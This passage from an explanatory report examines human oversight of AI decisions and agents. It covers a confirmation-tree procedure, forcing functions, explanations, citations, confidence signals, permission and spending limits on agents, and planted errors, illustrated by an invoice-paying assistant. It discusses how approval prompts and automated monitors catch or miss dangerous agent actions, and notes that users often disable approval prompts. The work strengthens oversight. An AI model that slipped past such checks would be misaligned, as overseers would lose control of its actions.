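Under the Act's original text, these duties apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A company would need to check which date now applies to its system. Paying supplier invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would probably not cover the assistant in any case.

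Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks requiring people to oversee algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight required, because they can't reliably tell an algorithm's good outputs from its bad ones. He also argued that the policies legitimise faulty systems. An agency can adopt an algorithm that it couldn't defend on its own merits, point to the human overseer as the safeguard, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

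Green's first objection fits much of the evidence on approval. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven, and a law requiring their approval would not have changed that. The objection is weaker where people have information the system lacks, or where they already do the task well, as the Swedish radiologists did. Green would not simply remove the human. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he wants it to show evidence that people can carry out the proposed oversight, and to submit that evidence to democratic review. He was writing about government decisions such as bail and benefits, before companies began to delegate office work to AI agents.

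### A named person or a signature

Defenders of oversight reply that Green's criticism applies to mere sign-off, not to a named person with the time to check and the authority to intervene. Wiles recommends that each agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make adds that the owner must be able to change the workflow or suspend it.

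Simple arithmetic can show that a reviewer couldn't have properly checked everything they signed. If an agent makes 400 recommendations a day and a proper review takes two minutes, reviewing them all would take more than 13 hours. A company that allows one hour for the work gives its reviewer nine seconds per recommendation. The company could still have real oversight if the reviewer spent that hour on the 30 riskiest cases, but then it should not claim that a person reviews every recommendation.

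Hvizdalova suggests using the approval rate as another test, on the grounds that a reviewer who approves 99% of proposals is probably a rubber stamp. A rate that high is a reason to look closer, but it isn't proof, because even a perfect reviewer approves nearly everything when bad proposals are rare. A company would learn more from what share of the bad proposals its reviewer stopped.

Naming an owner can also create a moral crumple zone if the company names the most junior person involved while others make all the real decisions. Donna Wilczek of Basware, which makes invoice-processing software, told ITPro that accountability should follow "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". On this view, an executive is accountable for the decision to let an agent make payments, and an employee is accountable only for the cases they could realistically judge.

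The case for named owners is sensible but mostly untested. Wiles's experiment compared labels for the AI and did not include a group with a named owner, and the people quoted by ITPro are mostly executives speaking from experience. Even managers who thought of the AI as their own tool and took most of the blame found only about 40% of the errors in the 20 minutes they had.

In the accounts office, a real owner would need the power to stop the assistant from paying without delivery records, or to postpone the supplier payments until the payroll was done. The employee could do neither, so naming them as the owner would have changed little that afternoon.

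## What reduces the errors of a human–AI pair?

Having the person and the AI judge a case separately before comparing answers is the measure with the best evidence, although it takes more human work. Explanations of the AI's answers, and steps that make people think harder, help in some settings and do harm in others. The case for limiting what an agent can do rests mostly on engineering judgement, but such limits work even when nobody is paying attention.

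### Separate judgements and a tiebreak

An AI's advice can lead a person to abandon a right answer, and a person can stick with a wrong one. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure meant to avoid both problems in decisions with two possible answers.

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case without seeing the person's answer.
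3. If the two agree, their answer is final.
4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final.

Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *a* the accuracy of the AI. If all their errors are independent, the accuracy of the tree is

*h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. The average number of people who judge each case is

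2 − [*h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *a*)]

because the second person steps in only when the first person and the AI disagree. The table works through 1,000 cases with people who are right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time.

| First person | AI | Cases | Cases for the second person | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 720 | 0 | 720 |
| right | wrong | 80 | 80 | 64 |
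| wrong | right | 180 | 180 | 144 |
| wrong | wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 260 | 928 |

The tree gets 928 cases right, compared with 900 for the AI alone and 800 for one person, and takes 1,260 human judgements. A majority vote among three people, with the third voting only when the first two disagree, would get 896 right and take 2,320 judgements.

The tree overrules the AI only when two people disagree with it, so it is more accurate than the AI only if two people who agree are right more often than the AI. In this example, both people are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. The tree can therefore improve on an AI that is right 90% of the time, but would do worse than one that is right 96% of the time. If the second person always repeated the first person's errors, the tree would be right only 80% of the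 time.

Berger's team tested the tree on six existing sets of decisions, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and criminal rearrests. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six sets. People made some of the same errors as each other and as the AI, so a tiebreak could correct fewer of them. The tree is therefore most useful where a law or a hospital's rules require a person to approve each decision, or where nobody yet knows whether the AI can be trusted alone.

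### How the tree compares with advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten sets of decisions. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by about 4.5 points in the pooled results. It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. The table shows how often each method reached the right answer after a person and the AI disagreed.

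| | Person who sees the AI's advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their first answer, whether they or the AI was right. The second person had no first answer to defend, so they sided with a correct AI twice as often. They also sided with a wrong AI more often, partly because cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too. The AI was right 77% of the time across the ten sets, so the tree gained more correct answers than it lost.

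In the accounts office, this weakness would matter if the employee remembered the supplier's phone call and objected to the old packaging invoice. A colleague who judged the invoice from the ledger alone would probably side with the assistant, and the tree's decision would go against the only person who knew the truth. The employee could explain the objection, but the colleague's judgement would then be less independent.

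The results also depend on who breaks the tie. The least accurate third of people gained eight points from the tree compared with AI advice, and the most accurate third gained about two. People paired with a weak tiebreaker did slightly worse than with AI advice. Berger's team therefore suggests reserving the most accurate people for breaking ties. The tree also did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which people alone were right only 51% of the time.

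Both studies assembled their trees afterwards from answers people had given separately. The participants didn't know that a colleague might settle the case, so the results don't capture any loafing that this knowledge might cause. The tree also needs at least one person to judge every case in full. That suits a hospital where a doctor reads every scan anyway, but a company that delegates forty invoices to an AI agent to save an employee's time would lose that saving.

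### Keeping the AI independent too

The AI's judgment can lose its independence as easily as the person's. In a randomised trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked through difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some consulted the AI from the start. Others wrote their own answers first, then pasted them into the chat along with the case. The AI had hidden instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers.

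In a sample of 58 cases from one trial, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. Doctors who shared their diagnoses before getting the AI's second opinion therefore often got their own opinion back. The simplest remedy is probably to give the AI the case without the person's answer and compare the two answers afterwards, though the trial did not test this.

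### Making people answer first

A cognitive forcing function is a design step that interrupts automatic acceptance of an AI's answer, for instance by making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots that also reviews this research, concludes that in one-off decisions such steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three different forcing steps failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

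Everett's trial tested fairly directly whether it helps to answer before seeing the AI's view, and found no benefit. Doctors who answered first scored 82% on average, and those who could use the AI from the start scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who had the AI from the start scored nearly nine points higher. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources, so in this trial having the AI mattered more than when it gave its opinion. The AI's second opinions may have been less useful to the doctors who answered first because it copied their answers.

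Mastrianni and colleagues report that forcing steps, such as delaying the AI's recommendation or asking the person for a provisional answer first, can reduce acceptance of right recommendations as well as wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a forcing step lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers alike by ten percentage points. The pair then avoids 10 errors from over-reliance but adds 90 from under-reliance. The step would reduce total errors only if it lowered acceptance of wrong answers by more than nine times as many percentage points as acceptance of right ones.

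People also tend to find systems with a forcing step less useful, and the step takes time. Mastrianni's team cites an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when the AI's recommendation came first. A forcing step may therefore be hardest to justify when the employee is rushed, which is also when they are most likely to skip a check.

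Some newer forcing steps ask people to question an AI's plan before accepting its work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate fault. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions.

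The assumptions group missed fewer faults than the "what if" group. The paper's summary calls the assumptions questions the most effective way to reduce over-reliance, but that group did not differ reliably from people who had no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions questions were associated with less accurate feedback. The same analysis reversed which tasks were easy and which were hard, so a scoring mix-up may be responsible. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence for adding such questions to an agent's plans.

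### Why explanations cut both ways

An AI's explanation gives a person another reason to accept its answer. It helps them tell right answers from wrong ones only if the explanations for wrong answers look less convincing. If both look convincing, people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, which improves their overall accuracy when the AI is usually right.

Suppose that explanations lead people to accept 90% of the AI's right answers instead of 80%, and 60% of its wrong answers instead of 40%. The table shows the effect over 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

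| AI's accuracy | Errors without explanations | Errors with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 accepted + 180 rejected = 220 | 60 accepted + 90 rejected = 150 |
| 60% | 160 accepted + 120 rejected = 280 | 240 accepted + 60 rejected = 300 |

("Accepted" counts wrong answers that people followed, and "rejected" counts right answers that they turned down.)

Over-reliance rises by half in both rows, but total errors fall in the first and rise in the second. At these acceptance rates, explanations reduce total errors only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

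In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources worked better: they reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones, though by less than explanations did. People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did, so people can't rely on contradictions to spot errors.

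Sources can mislead people when they seem to support a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctors rated whether each citation supported the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

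| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor was wrong and the AI right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| The doctor was right and the AI wrong: doctor kept their answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting the citations was reasonable. In the disagreements where one side was right and a citation seemed to support the AI, the AI was right 121 times and the doctor 23 times. By following the AI in these cases, doctors corrected 93 wrong answers and abandoned 15 right ones. Citations were the doctors' best clue that an answer was good, but they also made doctors more likely to accept the AI's remaining errors.

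The lower row of the table is based on only 48 decisions. The experiment didn't vary the citations at random, so doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more favorably. A hospital that adopts such a system would need to check whether the cited passages support the answers, because readers may not notice when they don't.

The format of the AI's explanation also affects errors. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press summary of a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports that radiologists diagnosed best when the AI showed its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors are used to, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, possibly because a list gives them less to check than step-by-step reasoning does. This would fit five studies with 731 people, cited in *AI Watchdog*, in which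 explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.

An explanation would have done little to help the accounts employee. "Paid because the invoice matches the ledger" is true and easy to check, but it doesn't show that the ledger was wrong.

### Showing people where to look

A confidence display can direct a person's attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. It marks 800 as high confidence and gets 97% of those right, and marks 200 as low confidence and gets 62% of those right. A person who checks only the 200 will see 76 of the 100 errors while reviewing a fifth of the cases. The other 24 errors are marked high confidence, which will probably make them harder to catch than if they had no mark.

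Kim and colleagues cite experiments on highlighting uncertain passages and adding phrases that express doubt. Some kinds of signal helped people rely on AI appropriately, and others didn't. An uncertainty display is also limited to the uncertainty that the system can detect. The assistant would have shown high confidence in the packaging invoice because every field matched.

A signal can also flag a decision as important without recommending anything. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players. At critical moments, an AI revealed the best move in some games and in others told the player only that the moment was critical. Players who saw the best move did better on that move but worse on the moves that followed. Players who got only the warning improved less on the critical move, but they also played better afterward. For expert players, the warning brought more than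 70% of the benefit of seeing the move.

Weaker players gained less from the warning, and the researchers note that such signals take time and effort to use. Similar warnings may therefore suit an experienced bookkeeper with time to think better than an exhausted one at the deadline. The chess AI was almost always right about which moments mattered, whereas payment software would raise many more false alarms.

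### Limits on what an agent can do

Checking catches some errors, and limits on what an agent can do reduce the damage from the rest. These limits don't depend on anyone's attention. If the company caps the assistant's payments at 50,000 a day and the bank or payment software enforces the cap, the assistant can't pay out more than that in a day, even if it or the employee makes a mistake or is deceived by a fraudster.

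| Measure | What supports it | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to read and prepare, but not to send or delete | Incidents and engineering judgement | Someone or something else has to take the last step | Somebody widens the access to save time |
| Reversible actions, such as saved versions or delayed payments | Incidents and engineering judgement | Storage, and money that leaves later | The backup fails, or nobody notices the error in time |
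| Spending limits | Arithmetic and engineering judgement | Large genuine payments have to wait | Many small wrong payments stay under the limit |
| Human review of a few important choices | Experiments on parts of the idea | The reviewer's time | The harmful action is not among those under review |

The incidents described earlier, such as Summer Yue's lost emails and William Baude's recovered syllabus, are good evidence for the first two measures. But incident reports can't show how often a limit prevents harm, how much useful work it blocks, or how people respond to the inconvenience. Many users of coding agents turned off their approval prompts, and a company could similarly raise a spending limit during one busy month and never lower it.

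Delaying some irreversible actions can give people time to cancel them. If payment software waits until the next morning before sending money to a new account, anyone who spots a mistake that evening can still cancel the payment. The delay does little harm when the invoice isn't due for a week, but it only helps if someone checks the payment before the software sends it.

Human review works best when people are asked about only a few consequential choices and can judge each one from what is on the screen. Anthropic's approval experiment supports asking people less often, and Yan's results fit the case for plain wording, but neither study compared prompts with all three features to ordinary prompts. An automated check like Anthropic's, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, could screen routine actions so that people see fewer requests.

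When an AI agent asks a person to approve a payment to a changed account, a clear request might read: "Pay this supplier 4,300 to an account it has never used before. The new number came by email yesterday." A reviewer who knows nothing about software can see what could go wrong and whom to call. "Update supplier record and continue?" could describe the same action, but it omits the amount, the fact that the account is new, and how the new number arrived.

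### Time, a second person and planted errors

Protected checking time is time set aside for a person to do the check, with no other task competing for it. The evidence that it helps is indirect. In several experiments, people relied more on AI when they were short of time or had more to do, so removing that pressure should help. In the earlier cost example, a check cost the employee 60 on a deadline day and 10 on an ordinary one, so moving it to the next morning would remove most of the cost. This won't work if the payment can't wait, if the next morning is just as busy, or if the ledger lacks the information needed for the check.

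Adding a second person has better evidence behind it, especially in medicine. Berger and colleagues note that European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram independently. In Cymek's inspection experiments, pairs found more targets than people working alone. Because this takes two people to do the work of one, it makes sense to reserve it for irreversible steps. If about 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for agents built on its systems, the second person would review about eight actions in 1,000. The second review is much less useful if the second person can see that the first has approved, or if both work from the same faulty record.

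Planted errors test whether reviewers are still paying attention. For years, airport software has inserted images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, then told the security officer whether they spotted the weapon. Anthropic's approval experiment used the same idea. Planted errors let a company measure what share of errors a reviewer catches, which it can't learn from an approval rate.

Planting errors may also keep reviewers more alert, because more of their suspicions would be correct. In the earlier example, only 14% of a checker's suspicions were correct when 1% of outputs were wrong. If planted errors raised the share of wrong outputs to 6%, about half of the suspicions would be correct. The mammography study with extra cancers offers weak support for this effect on alertness.

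An accounts department would struggle to measure one person's catch rate this way. If it planted one error a month and the reviewer caught 10 of 12 in a year, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. Planting more errors would narrow that range but take more of the reviewer's time. The payment software must also stop every planted payment from going out. The easiest errors to plant, such as a wrong amount, may be unlike the ones that matter. A reviewer could catch every wrong amount and still miss an invoice for a delivery that never came.

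### The month-end invoices, redesigned

On the last afternoon of the month, the employee types the same instruction as before and starts work on the payroll. This time the assistant can read the ledger and prepare payments, but it can't send money, move it between accounts or change a supplier's bank details. It prepares forty payments and passes them to the company's payment software, an ordinary program that follows fixed rules.

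Under one rule, the software holds any payment to an account that has changed since the supplier's last invoice. This rule would have stopped the fraudster in the earlier variation, but not the double payment, because the packaging supplier's account never changed. The company therefore adds a second rule to hold all payments to any supplier with two open invoices. The software holds three payments, two to the packaging supplier and one to a supplier with a new account number. It sends the other 37 before the bank's cut-off.

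The next morning, a colleague who isn't busy closing payroll reviews the three held payments. The screen shows the supplier, the amount, the account and the reason for the hold, but no recommendation from the assistant. The colleague checks the packaging deliveries, finds none for the older invoice, cancels it and releases the corrected one. For the changed account, the colleague phones the supplier on a number from an old contract, not the one in the email.

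| Step | What it costs | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant prepares but can't send | Setting up separate permissions | Any wrong payment that no rule holds |
| A rule holds changed bank details | A phone call and a day's delay for every genuine change | Fraud by a new supplier, whose first account number is already false |
| A rule holds double invoices | Needless holds for suppliers that bill every week | A single invoice for goods that never arrived |
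| A colleague confirms the held payments | About half an hour of the colleague's time | Errors in the delivery records, and whatever the colleague misses |

Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 payments are wrong, and that the rules hold 500 payments for the colleague to check, including 40 of the wrong ones. If the colleague catches 80% of those 40, the company stops 32 wrong payments and lets 18 through, because no rule held 10 of them and the colleague missed the other eight. At ten minutes each, the 500 checks take about 83 hours. Checking all 10,000 payments would take about 1,667 hours, and the reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of the errors, because only one payment in 200 would be wrong, instead of one in every 12 or 13.

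These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the rules. If half the suppliers billed weekly, the second rule would hold a large share of all payments. The colleague's list would then be as long and dull as the employee's was, and the colleague would have good reason to skim it. The company would do better to narrow the rule, for example to two invoices that list the same goods, even though it would then miss a few more double payments.
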